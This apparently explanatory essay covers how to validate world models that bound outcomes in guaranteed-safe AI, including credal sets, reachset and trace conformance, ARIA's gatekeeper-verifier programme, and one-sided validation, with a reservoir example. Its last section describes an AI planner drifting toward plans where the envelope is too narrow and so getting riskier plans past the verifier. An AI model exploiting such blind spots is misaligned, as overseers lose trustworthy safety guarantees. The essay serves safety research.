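# Validating world models that bound what can happen instead of predicting it

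## What does it mean for a world model to bound outcomes instead of predicting them?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and set out the three parts its members share. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *specification* states formally which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, relative to the world model, that the AI system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that others can check.

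Most AI safety work today relies on testing, which covers only the cases someone has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without human intervention. That record supports a failure rate below roughly one in a million miles, as long as road conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. A proof can cover every case the model allows, including untested ones.

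Checking the certificate confirms that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model fits the world, so we need a separate reason to trust the model. That reason could be that the model predicts well, or that whatever actually happens is among the outcomes it allows, even if it is useless for forecasting.

### A reservoir and two models of its inflow

Suppose an AI controller operates the gates of a reservoir. The reservoir overflows if its level goes above 100. Today the level is 60, and the gates can release at most 15 a day. The specification is that the reservoir does not overflow within some number of days. Each day the level changes by the inflow minus the release, so the world model has to supply the inflow.

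A *predictive model* gives one forecast, or one probability distribution, and its users judge it by how close it comes to what happens. If the model forecasts an inflow of 10 a day, a verifier can correctly prove from it that releasing 10 a day keeps the level at 60 forever. But if 25 a day arrives and the controller still releases 10, the level passes 100 on the third day.

An *envelope* gives a set of possible outcomes, or a set of probability distributions, and its purpose is to contain the true one. Here the envelope is an inflow of anything from 0 to 25 a day. The verifier now has to consider the worst sequence the envelope permits, which is 25 every day. With the gates fully open the level then rises by 10 a day, so that after $n$ days

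$$\text{level} \le 60 + (25 - 15)\,n.$$

The right-hand side reaches 100 on day four and 110 on day five, so we can prove that no overflow will occur through day four, but not through day five.

The four-day proof also restricts what the controller may do. If it releases only 10 on the first day, the worst case runs 75, 85, 95, 105, and the verifier has to reject the plan. Releasing 10 would have looked sensible if the controller had used only the forecast.

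The envelope is a poor forecast because it barely narrows down tomorrow's inflow, and four days in a row at 25 may never occur in the life of the dam. The proof still holds, because it depends only on the inflow never exceeding 25. An envelope that includes the real behaviour has *containment* and is called *valid*. *Tightness* is how little the envelope allows beyond what can really happen. If the river can never deliver more than 18 a day, then 0 to 25 is valid but loose. An envelope of 0 to 18 would also be valid, and its worst case rises by only 3 a day, so the proof would cover thirteen days instead of four.

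The extreme case is a *vacuous envelope*, which is so wide that it is certainly valid but proves nothing useful. For example, "the inflow is zero or more" cannot be wrong, but no setting of the gates is provably safe under it. How close a merely cautious envelope comes to being vacuous is a major practical question for a later section.

### The criterion of conservative over-approximation

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system by three criteria. The specification encodes the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximates them. An over-approximation,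 like an envelope, allows everything that can happen and possibly more.

The formal version of the definition builds this in. Let $S$ be the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ its possible observations. A world model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $\Delta(O \times S)$ stands for the probability distributions over what the AI observes next and which state follows, and $\mathcal{P}$ means that the model returns a *set* of such distributions. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

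A footnote to the definition confirms that a model with a single precise distribution counts, since a set can have just one member. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore permits an envelope without requiring one, though "if feasible" expresses a preference for one. The same paper also holds world models to the ordinary standard of forecasting. When it discusses language models that write world models as computer programs, it names high predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. Another footnote allows a model to leave many properties of the world unspecified and to be imprecise about the rest. The paper never says whether accuracy or containment takes priority when a model cannot achieve both.

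Its ranking of world models tends to favour containment. The scale orders approaches by how much safety they would give if they succeeded, from level 0, where assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data, to level 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means roughly that the simplified model never rules out something the detailed physics allows. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Such a guarantee cannot be wrong about the world, because it assumes nothing about it. For a physical specification like the reservoir's, level 5 is equivalent to using the vacuous envelope, and no controller could meet it, because some possible worlds contain a flood of any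 size.

### Why anyone would want a model that allows too much

One reason to bound outcomes is that many learned models are confidently wrong in situations unlike their training data, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. A model that widens its set of possibilities when it lacks evidence would at least err on the side of caution.

Another reason to bound outcomes is that many world models will have to include human beings. The paper doubts that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to human inspection, and notes that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It proposes modelling humans with *nondeterminism*, a notion from theoretical computer science. The model lists several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for each. This differs from randomness in that a random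 model of a coin gives heads a probability of one half, while a nondeterministic model only lists heads and tails as possible outcomes.

In the reservoir example, suppose that up to 5 of the 25 comes from a smaller dam upstream, whose human operator opens its gates at will. A predictive model would have to include the operator's habits, shift pattern and reaction to rain. The nondeterministic model allows any release between 0 and 5 a day, whatever the operator's reasons, and an auditor can check that range against the size of the gates. However, the proof must now also cover an operator who opens every gate at the worst possible moment, every day.

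*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, adds a mathematical reason for bounding outcomes, under the heading of epistemic conservatism. Replacing certainties with probabilities is more cautious, but it does not cover every kind of ignorance, because some spaces of possibilities have no given probability measure and no natural uniform one. The set of all policies the upstream operator might follow is plausibly such a space. The modeller would have to invent any distribution over it, and the proof would then depend on that invented distribution.

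Even in simple cases, a single probability distribution can imply more than anyone knows. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If we assume that heads has probability one half and that the tosses are independent, it follows that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. That confidence is unjustified when the bias is unknown. Safety proofs are open to the same error because they multiply small probabilities over many steps and rely on the result.

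One objection is that the world may be too complex for any adequate model, cautious or not. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. First, a model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, the AI systems that people fear most are ones that could carry out long plans reliably, and if the world is predictable enough for them, it should be predictable enough to model. Third, every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely writes them down. The second reply is the weakest, because the proposal needs models that humans can audit, and a capable planner may use a model that no human auditor could read. The third is fair, though it shows only that rival methods share the difficulty. The first reply directly addresses the objection, but it needs a precise way to represent uncertainty inside the model.

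### The forms an envelope can take

The simplest form is a *set of outcomes*, like the inflow of 0 to 25. It can rule out events entirely, so under this model, overflow within four days cannot happen. But a single day with an inflow of 26 falsifies the model, and few rivers have a maximum inflow that anyone can state with certainty.

An *interval on a probability* is less strict. The model might give the chance of a day above 25 as between 0 and 0.001, without choosing a value in that range. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives a small example. A robot has to make two moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that it arrives after two moves is then between $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The second move widens the interval from 0.3 to 0.45.

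The most general form is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not single one out. The usual definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, so that any mixture of two members is also a member. A credal set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) illustrates this with a draw from an urn in which both the number of balls and their proportions are unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions.

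An event's *upper probability* is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and its *lower probability* is the lowest. Halpern illustrates both with a bag of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 70 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has probability 0.3 under every distribution in the set, so its upper and lower probabilities are both 0.3. Blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 0.7, and the gap measures one's ignorance about blue. A safety specification normally sets a maximum for the upper probability of the bad event. This is equivalent to setting a minimum for the lower probability of avoiding it, because an event's lower probability is one minus the upper probability of its opposite.

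Now the reservoir again. Replace the flat claim that inflow never exceeds 25 with a weaker one: on any day, whatever came before, the chance of an inflow above 25 is at most 0.001. The credal set consists of every distribution over inflow sequences that respects this limit. If the controller keeps its gates fully open, an overflow within four days requires at least one day above 25, because the earlier proof rules it out otherwise. The chance of getting through all four days without one is at least $0.999^4$, so

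$$\overline{P}(\text{overflow within four days}) = 1 - 0.999^4 \approx 0.004.$$

No distribution in the set gives a higher probability, and one gives exactly this probability. In that distribution, the river delivers 26 with probability 0.001 each day and 25 otherwise, so a single day at 26 brings the level to 101 by day four. The lower probability is 0 because the set also contains rivers that never rise.

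The phrase "whatever came before" matters because wet days come in runs. Even if exceedances average one per thousand days, the chance of one could be far higher on the day after a storm, which is just when the controller would request its next four-day proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues do nearly the same calculation for a whole world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. They call this a very simple example, and the arithmetic is easy. But the value of $\epsilon$ is assumed, as 0.001 is in the reservoir calculation, and justifying either number would be most of what is needed to justify the model.

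Credal sets can preserve information that probability intervals lose, as an example from Halpern shows. Two bags each hold 100 marbles, which may be red, blue or yellow. You know only that the first bag has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and that the second has exactly as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same upper and lower probability for both bags. Then someone draws a marble and tells you it is not red. For the second bag, the probability of blue is now exactly one half, while for the first its lower probability is 0. The intervals do not capture the link between blue and yellow, which is needed to update correctly on the new information. An AI system that observes and acts day after day has to make such updates all the time.

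Shortcuts in the verifier's own computation can cause the same kind of loss, making an envelope looser without any added uncertainty about the world. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a program in which one unknown choice affects two branches, so that a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 are always equally likely. The expected score is therefore exactly 0 under every distribution in the credal set. A fast method that passes intervals through the program does not track that the two branches share the choice, so it returns the range from −5 to 5, which is valid but not tight.

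How much the unknowns in a model weaken its conclusions depends on the specification being checked, and some unknowns don't weaken them at all. Liell-Cock and Staton also model the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. When both of the doors the contestant didn't pick hide goats, the host can open either, and Liell-Cock and Staton assume nothing about how the host chooses. The upper and lower probabilities of winning by switching are still both two thirds. Similarly, the overflow proof for the reservoir doesn't use the lower end of the inflow range, so the model could be wildly wrong about droughts without affecting the proof.

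For a credal set, containment means that the true distribution lies inside the set. This assumes that a true distribution exists. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, supposing that the data-generating distribution is somewhere in the set but not known exactly. The committee picture from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't need the assumption, because a committee can represent someone's beliefs whether or not the world has chances for those beliefs to match. A safety guarantee does need it, because a proof built on a reasonable belief can still fail if the true distribution is outside the set. Credal sets can also guide the choice of actions. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) judge each plan by its lowest expected value over a set of admissible models, although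 their mathematics adds an offset term that an ordinary credal set lacks.

### Where the ARIA programme stands

Much of the money behind these ideas has come from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's founding thesis, also called Safeguarded AI and first published in February 2024, Dalrymple proposed mathematical models that, once audited by human teams, could serve as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might happen where an AI operates. A "gatekeeper" AI would use these models to work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains were meant to produce a scientific consensus that this approach was feasible in under fifteen years and could yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.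 Under Dalrymple's game-theoretic assumptions, rival developers would then have reason to agree to adopt it.

That plan has changed a good deal. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that ARIA had ended the selection process for a dedicated machine-learning team, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the same capabilities. The £18m set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple later became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59m and £22m of funding for eight cybersecurity projects. A planned second call for applications in physical systems will not go ahead.

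The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and focuses instead on making society more resilient. The modelling language is still meant to accommodate both Bayesian uncertainty, which a single probability distribution expresses, and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann lists the step from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the areas where the programme aims to make progress before it ends in late 2027.

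Envelopes suit security work. When Dalrymple and colleagues sketched a guaranteed-safe tool for translating computer code, their world model set constraints on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do, without forecasting which attack will come. But software is an easier test than a river, because engineers wrote the system and can read it. Ammann lists physical applications such as energy and transport for later, when the tools mature. Proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI tools to change that. As proof scales up, on Ammann's account, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so more of the remaining doubt about any guarantee would lie in its world model.

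## Why can a proof about a too-permissive model hold in the real world?

A short argument about sets shows that the four-day proof for the reservoir holds for the real river, and the same argument works for any valid envelope.

### The transfer argument

Let $R$ be the set of behaviours that the real system can produce under a given controller, $M$ the set that the model allows under the same controller, and $U$ the set of unsafe behaviours. For the reservoir, a behaviour is a sequence of daily levels, and $U$ contains every sequence that goes above 100. Then:

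1. Every real behaviour is a behaviour of the model: $R \subseteq M$.
2. No behaviour of the model is unsafe: $M \cap U = \varnothing$.
3. Therefore no real behaviour is unsafe: $R \cap U = \varnothing$.

An unsafe real behaviour would also belong to $M$, which would contradict line 2. Line 1 is containment, which only knowledge of the world can support. The verifier must prove line 2. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to software-controlled machines in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They compute the set of outputs that a model can reach at each time step and check that it does not overlap the unsafe region.

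The argument doesn't depend on how likely the model's behaviours are, or on whether most of them ever occur. Adding behaviours to $M$ cannot make line 1 false, though it makes line 2 harder to prove. If the verifier finds an unsafe behaviour in the model, as it does for day five, that doesn't show that the real river can behave that way.

With a predictive model, we can often prove line 2 but have no reason to believe line 1. Engineers call the required fit between model and system *conformance*. The *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, from UnCoVerCPS, a European project on verifying such machines, treats conformance as a condition for applying a property proven about the model to the system.

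Both $R$ and $M$ depend on the controller, so containment has to hold for anything the controller might do. Suppose the 0 to 25 range came from years of records rather than from physical limits such as the size of the upstream gates. An AI controller might lower the reservoir faster than anyone had before, and the upstream operator might respond by releasing more water than the records show. The range would then be wrong, even though it was right for the old controller.

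For a credal set, the argument becomes a chain of inequalities. Let $P^*$ be the true distribution under the controller, $\overline{P}$ the upper probability, $b$ the bound that the verifier certifies, and $\delta$ the highest probability of the bad event that the specification accepts. Then

$$P^*(\text{bad}) \le \overline{P}(\text{bad}) \le b \le \delta.$$

The first inequality holds because the credal set contains $P^*$. The second requires a sound verifier, one whose bound is never too low. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and sound bounds begin at level 9. At level 6 the verifier's estimate converges only if the computation runs forever, so an estimate taken after an hour could be too low, and the second inequality would then fail. Checking the third only requires comparing $b$ with $\delta$. The reservoir's $b$ was 0.004, so it meets a specification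 with $\delta = 0.005$.

Any chance that the true distribution is outside the credal set must be added to the risk bound. If auditors put that chance at 0.01, they can only claim that the risk of overflow is at most $0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014$, which is too high to meet the reservoir's specification. Even if they proved that overflow is impossible within the model, the bound would still be 0.01.

### Sound abstraction

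The argument so far assumes that the model's behaviour and the world's are described in the same terms, but they rarely are. A real reservoir has waves, silt and an uneven floor, while the model represents it with one number a day. To say that the model contains the real behaviour, we need a rule for translating between the two.

Dalrymple and colleagues call this condition *sound abstraction* and define it in a footnote, in the notation of category theory. The definition compares two procedures that start from the same detailed state of the world. The first runs the detailed dynamics for one step, then describes the result in the model's terms. The second describes the starting state in the model's terms, then runs the model for one step. The abstraction is sound if the second procedure allows every result that the first can produce.

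Suppose the model records the river's level to the nearest ten. The real level is 64, which the model records as 60. A quiet day adds 2, bringing the real level to 66, which rounds to 70. But a model that adds 2 to 60 and rounds again stays at 60, so it rules out what actually happened. A sound model must let a recorded 60 become either 60 or 70. This nondeterminism comes entirely from the rounding, not from uncertainty about the river. The verifier must also treat a recorded 100 as an overflow, because real levels of up to almost 105 round to it.

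The starting state needs its own envelope, because a proof can fail even when the model's dynamics are sound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. In the reservoir example, if the gauge reads 60 but the true level is 63, the worst case on day four is 103, and the proof fails even though the inflow stayed within its range.

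### Three strengths of containment

A "behaviour" could mean the output at each moment, the whole sequence of outputs, or the internal states as well, and each reading gives a different kind of containment. Engineers have defined many such relations, and the survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares several. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), uses three. In their terms, an *output* is what the instruments measure, a *trace* is the sequence of values over a whole run, and a *state* is a description complete enough that the past adds no information about the future.

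- **Reachset conformance** requires that, at each time step, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the real system can reach. It carries over claims that an output never occurs, such as "the level never goes above 100", along with other properties that can be written in a logic of reachable sets.
- **Trace conformance** requires that the model can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs that the system can produce. It also carries over claims about order and duration, such as "the level never stays above 90 for three days running". Formally, these are properties in linear temporal logic.
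- **Simulation conformance** requires that the model can reproduce every sequence of states and outputs together. It carries over claims about the states too, including those that no instrument reports in normal operation. Checking it against data requires measurements of the full state, which are available, for example, when the "real" system is itself a detailed computer model.

Each relation has to hold for every starting state and every sequence of inputs under which the system can operate.

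A pendulum example from the same paper shows how the first two differ. The pendulum hangs at rest, and a single disturbance shifts its angle by either $a$ or $-a$. It has no velocity yet, so it is still there at the next reading. The angle can therefore be $a$ or $-a$ at each of the two readings. Combining these two sets freely gives four sequences, including $a$ followed by $-a$, which the pendulum cannot produce because the second reading always equals the first. Lützow and colleagues call such a sequence *spurious*.

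Suppose a faulty model has the pendulum always switch sides, so that its only traces are $(a, -a)$ and $(-a, a)$. At each reading, the model can reach exactly the angles that the real pendulum can reach, so it is reachset-conformant. But it reproduces neither of the two real traces. A verifier could correctly prove from this model that the pendulum is never on the left twice in a row, and the real pendulum would violate that claim half the time if the two disturbances were equally likely. A proof that the angle never exceeds $a$ would still hold for the real pendulum.

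One remedy is to run the proof on every combination of values from the per-step sets. If each real reading lies in its set, the real sequence is among these combinations, along with spurious ones. The verifier would then find $(-a, -a)$ among the four sequences and reject the false claim. However, it may also reject true claims because of sequences that never happen. The gap between per-step and whole-sequence containment matters in practice. When Lützow and colleagues fitted models to data for per-step containment only, the models reproduced none of the new traces, although their sets were about as large as those of the trace-conformant models.

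*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring claims that an output never occurs. The transfer argument shows that it is sufficient. To see why it is necessary, suppose the system can reach some output on day three that the model cannot. Then "that output never occurs on day three" can be proved in the model but is false in reality. Any gap in the envelope makes some safety claim false in this way, though the claim may be unimportant.

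They also warn that programs usually over-approximate reachable sets, computing sets larger than the true ones. The program used for the safety proof must over-approximate at least as much as the one used to check the measurements. Suppose an engineer confirms that all the measurements lie inside the sets computed by a crude program, then runs the proof with a sharper program whose sets are smaller. Some of the measurements may lie outside the smaller sets, and the proof then relies on a containment that nobody has checked.

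### From one step to many

A modeller usually describes what can happen in one step, and the verifier repeats that step to cover a longer period. Lützow and colleagues prove when this is valid for a measured run. Suppose that from each state the system visited, the model can reach the next measured state and output under some permitted disturbance. Because a state contains everything relevant about the past, the model can restart from each one. Applying the disturbances that explain the single steps in sequence then reproduces the whole run. The model's long run must start from the true initial state and allow at least as much modelling error at each step as the single-step check did.

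The argument fails for the pendulum's angle because the angle is not a state. Two pendulums at the same angle can have different velocities and so move differently afterwards. The reservoir's level is a state in our model only because the inflow may be anything from 0 to 25, whatever happened the day before. If the modeller narrowed that range after dry days, the state would also have to include how wet the ground is. We relied on the same condition, "whatever came before", when we multiplied 0.999 by itself four times for the credal set.

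Widening a model doesn't always make it contain the data, because the added uncertainty has to be in the right equation. In the equations that Lützow and colleagues use for the pendulum, torque changes the velocity, and the velocity then changes the angle. Suppose a modeller allows uncertainty in the torque and in the sensor but none in the step from velocity to angle. If two successive measured states violate that step even slightly, no amount of extra uncertainty in the torque will make the model contain them.

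### From parts to a whole

Nobody is likely to build or check a model of a power grid or a hospital in one piece. Ammann therefore makes compositional modelling, or building large models from smaller ones, a central aim of the ARIA programme's theoretical work. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues support this approach by proving that if each part's model is reachset-conformant, the combined model is too, whether the parts form a chain, run side by side on a shared input, or are connected in a feedback loop. Applying the result repeatedly extends it to any block diagram built from these three kinds of connection.

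The proof relies on one property: adding inputs to a model's input set never removes any outputs. In a chain of parts, the first model's output set contains the real signal, so the second model receives every input that the second real part could receive, and the same holds for each later part. The links between parts also need envelopes, for example to cover transmission errors, and engineers can usually take these from the interface specification.

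If the system has feedback, the proof also requires that each part's input depend only on outputs from earlier time steps. Each step's bound can then be proved from the bounds before it. Without the delay, the proof would be circular, because proving either the input bound or the output bound would require assuming the other. An AI controller that sets today's gates from yesterday's level meets this condition.

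When one part feeds signals to another, the proof passes on every combination of the per-step sets, including spurious sequences, because containment can otherwise be lost. Suppose the side-switching pendulum model feeds a device that adds the two readings. The real total is $2a$ or $-2a$. If we run only the model's own traces through the device, the total is always 0, so the combined model lacks containment even though both parts had it. Passing on all four combinations gives totals of $-2a$, 0 and $2a$, which include both possible real totals.

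Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried the method on a car brake mounted on a test bench. A hydraulic unit turns a commanded pressure into real pressure at the brake, and friction turns that pressure into braking torque. They treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and modelled it with a small neural network, and they modelled the friction with a short physical formula. Both models included bounded error terms. They calibrated each model separately on eight braking tests, which included wet and corroded brakes. The combined model gave a range for the torque directly from the commanded pressure, and the measured torques lay inside it. The problem of spurious sequences does not arise here, because in the friction model the torque at each moment depends only on the pressure at that moment.

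This is weak evidence about new situations. The two models had been calibrated on the same eight tests, so the theorem already implied that the combined range would enclose those tests. All eight also used the same commanded pressure, and according to the paper, useful guarantees would need many more tests with varied inputs. The experiment does show a drawback of assembling a model from parts, because the combined range was wider than that of a physics-based model of the whole brake with its errors calibrated jointly. Separate calibration doesn't account for links between the parts' errors, much as the fast interval method in the earlier example from Liell-Cock and Staton didn't account for a shared choice.

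In return, engineers have far less to analyse. A system of ten parts, each available in three versions, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ configurations but needs only 30 part models. Any change to a system, even a software update, can break containment that was checked earlier. When the team doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, the new run left the brake's old envelope between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. With separate models, engineers need to recalibrate only the part that changed.

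Statistical guarantees combine too. *Coverage* is the probability that a new case, drawn from a stated distribution, falls inside the envelope. The whole system can miss (fall outside its envelope) only if at least one part misses, so its chance of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' chances. This holds even if the parts tend to miss together. A system of ten parts that each miss 1% of cases could miss up to 10%. Each part's tests have to be representative of the conditions it will meet inside the assembled system.

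### Cautious about what?

A model must contain every real behaviour only if we want every claim of the form "this output never occurs" to carry over. For a single specification, it is enough that for each real behaviour, the model has one at least as bad *by that specification*. For example, with the gates fully open, a model with an inflow of exactly 25 every day excludes nearly everything the river really does, but it still supports the overflow proof because less water would only lower the level. Whether a model is conservative therefore depends on the specification as well as the model.

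Suppose a modeller who worries about floods raises the lowest assumed inflow from 0 to 5. This removes behaviours from the model, including drought, even though adding water looks cautious. The overflow proof doesn't change, but suppose a second specification requires the level to stay at 20 or above so that a town can draw its water, and the gates must always release at least 5 a day for the river below. Under the new range, inflow always at least matches a release of 5, so the verifier can prove that a controller releasing 5 a day never lets the level drop below 60. If the river then dries up, the level falls from 60 by 5 a day and reaches 15 on day nine. The original range would have supported a proof for only eight days.

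It also matters whether the model gives extra freedom to the environment or to the AI. Letting the inflow vary more than it really does is cautious, because the controller has more to cope with. But if the model lets the gates release up to 20 when they can really release only 15, the proof may depend on an option the controller doesn't have.

Some specifications need bounds in both directions at once. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm *relative to doing nothing*. If $\pi$ is the AI's plan and $0$ stands for inaction, the added risk satisfies

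$$P^*_\pi(\text{harm}) - P^*_0(\text{harm}) \le \overline{P}_\pi(\text{harm}) - \underline{P}_0(\text{harm}),$$

where $\underline{P}$ is the lower probability. The plan needs an upper bound and inaction needs a lower one.

Suppose the chance that a village below the dam floods is between 0.05 and 0.08 under the AI's plan, and between 0.02 and 0.10 if nobody touches the gates. The specification allows an added risk of at most 0.01. A sound comparison subtracts the lowest risk of inaction from the highest risk under the plan, which gives $0.08 - 0.02 = 0.06$, so the verifier has to reject the plan. Comparing the two worst cases would instead give $0.08 - 0.10 = -0.02$, and the plan would appear to make the village safer. A model that overestimates every danger also overestimates the danger of inaction, so comparing worst cases can make almost any intervention look like an improvement.

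The sound comparison may overstate the difference between the plan and inaction, because it compares the worst possible river under the plan with the best possible river under inaction, though the real river is the same in both cases. A model that runs both cases through the same weather can compute the largest difference directly, which is never more than 0.06 and may be much less. But the model must then represent how the two cases are linked, and that link also needs justification.

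Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm with a similar structure. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. One way to prove that an action causes no harm is to show that its outcome is never worse than the default, which requires a default that is not set too low. The other is to show that no alternative would have led to a better outcome, which requires a model that includes everything good the alternatives could have achieved.

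Specifications can also require that something good happens. In formal methods, a "safety" property in the strict sense requires that something bad never happens, so any violation happens at a definite moment. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the most important requirements of any kind, and their example of a household robot has to clean rooms and bring people things. Reachset conformance alone is often too weak to prove that something good will happen. In the side-switching model, the pendulum is always on the right at one of the two readings, but the real one may stay on the left throughout. A per-step proof works if every state the model can reach at some fixed time counts as success. Otherwise the proof needs trace conformance or has to cover every combination of states from the per-step sets.

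A permissive model can't by itself prove that something is *possible*, because it may contain a route to success that the real system lacks. If the model overstates how much water the gates can release, operators may be able to drain the reservoir in five days in the model but not in reality. Supporting a claim of possibility requires the opposite containment, in which every route in the model also exists in the real system.

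Even with full trace conformance, an envelope may be too loose to prove that anything good happens. If daily inflow can be anything from 0 to 25, nobody can prove that the reservoir will ever refill, because the envelope allows the river to stay dry forever. The usual fix is to add an assumption, such as a total inflow of at least 100 over any thirty days. This assumption removes behaviours from the model, so it needs separate evidence that the river never behaves in those ways.

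## What would one-sided validation have to show?

The transfer argument depends on containment, which needs evidence from outside the model. *One-sided validation* means gathering evidence that reality stays inside the envelope, without asking that the envelope be close to reality. The claim it has to support covers every situation in the operating domain (the conditions under which the AI is meant to work), every plan of action the AI may choose, every step up to the horizon of the proof, and every outcome the specification mentions. In symbols,

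$$\forall s \in D,\; \forall a \in A,\; \forall t \le T,\; \forall i \in I:\quad y_{i,t}(s,a) \in Y_{i,t}(s,a),$$

where $s$ is a situation, $a$ a plan, $y_{i,t}(s,a)$ any value that outcome $i$ can really take at step $t$, and $Y_{i,t}(s,a)$ the set of values that the envelope allows. For a credal set, the claim is about probabilities: whatever has happened so far, the true distribution over what comes next belongs to the set.

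### Situations, steps and outcomes

Some evidence covers all situations. The size of the upstream gates, for example, limits the upstream operator's release in every season. Rainfall has no such limit, so the modeller has to rely on a sample of past days, which supports conclusions only about similar situations. Lützow and colleagues prove statistical guarantees for their fitted envelopes, but these require the test runs to come from the same distribution as the runs in which people will later use the model. Test engineers often choose inputs that push a system especially hard, and the guarantee then applies to their test programme rather than to ordinary operation.

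Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift. For models derived from physics, they suggest a partial remedy in which the specification requires the system to stay within conditions where the physical theories are known to be accurate. The verifier then has to prove this as well. It could likewise prove that a reservoir controller keeps the level within a tested range. It could not prove that the climate will stay within the range of the records, so someone has to monitor the climate during operation.

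Short tests can support a claim about a long period only if the measured state is complete, and slow changes often make it incomplete. Silt takes up room in a reservoir, so after some decades an inflow that used to raise the level by 25 might raise it by 27. A year of daily tests would not reveal this. Lützow and colleagues' test runs, on a simulated pendulum and an industrial robot, lasted half a second, which is too short to reveal wear. Steps within a run also share causes, so ten steps from one run are weaker evidence than ten separate runs. The guarantee is therefore based on the number of runs, even when the model has to pass a check at every step.

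An outcome can show that an envelope is wrong only if someone measures it. In the robot experiment, Lützow and colleagues smoothed the recorded angles, velocities and torques and kept one reading every tenth of a second. They note that their guarantees apply to the smoothed signals. A jolt lasting a few hundredths of a second could hurt a person standing next to the robot and still disappear in the smoothing. Variables that the model leaves out also go unchecked. If the reservoir model has no variable for water seeping through the dam, no amount of seepage can contradict it, even though the specification may well be about what happens to the village below.

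Some outcomes could not be observed with any instrument, so they cannot be compared with the envelope. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be able to refer to hypothetical facts, such as how a group of wise humans would judge a result. A limit on harm relative to doing nothing raises a similar problem, because once the AI acts, nobody can observe what inaction would have led to. Containment for such quantities has to be supported by argument, or by experiments that compare similar cases with and without the AI.

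### Every action the AI may choose

Actions are the hardest part of the claim, because an AI searches for plans that score highly under the model and, in a guaranteed-safe system, that the verifier approves, rather than choosing actions at random. Where the envelope is too narrow, the verifier checks too few bad outcomes and approves riskier plans than it would elsewhere. A planner looking for the most rewarding approved plan will tend to choose plans there, even if nobody designed it to evade the verifier.

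Suppose the upstream operator reacts to how our gates open and close during the day, and a learned envelope gives a separate inflow range for each of a million gate patterns. For all but 100 patterns, the range is 0 to 25, which is correct. The other 100 were recorded only during dry spells, and the envelope gives 0 to 12 for them, though inflow could still reach 25. Containment holds for a randomly chosen pattern with probability 99.99%. Someone who tests 10,000 random patterns has a 37% chance of missing all the faulty ones, and testing a faulty one exposes the error only if more than 12 arrives during the test.

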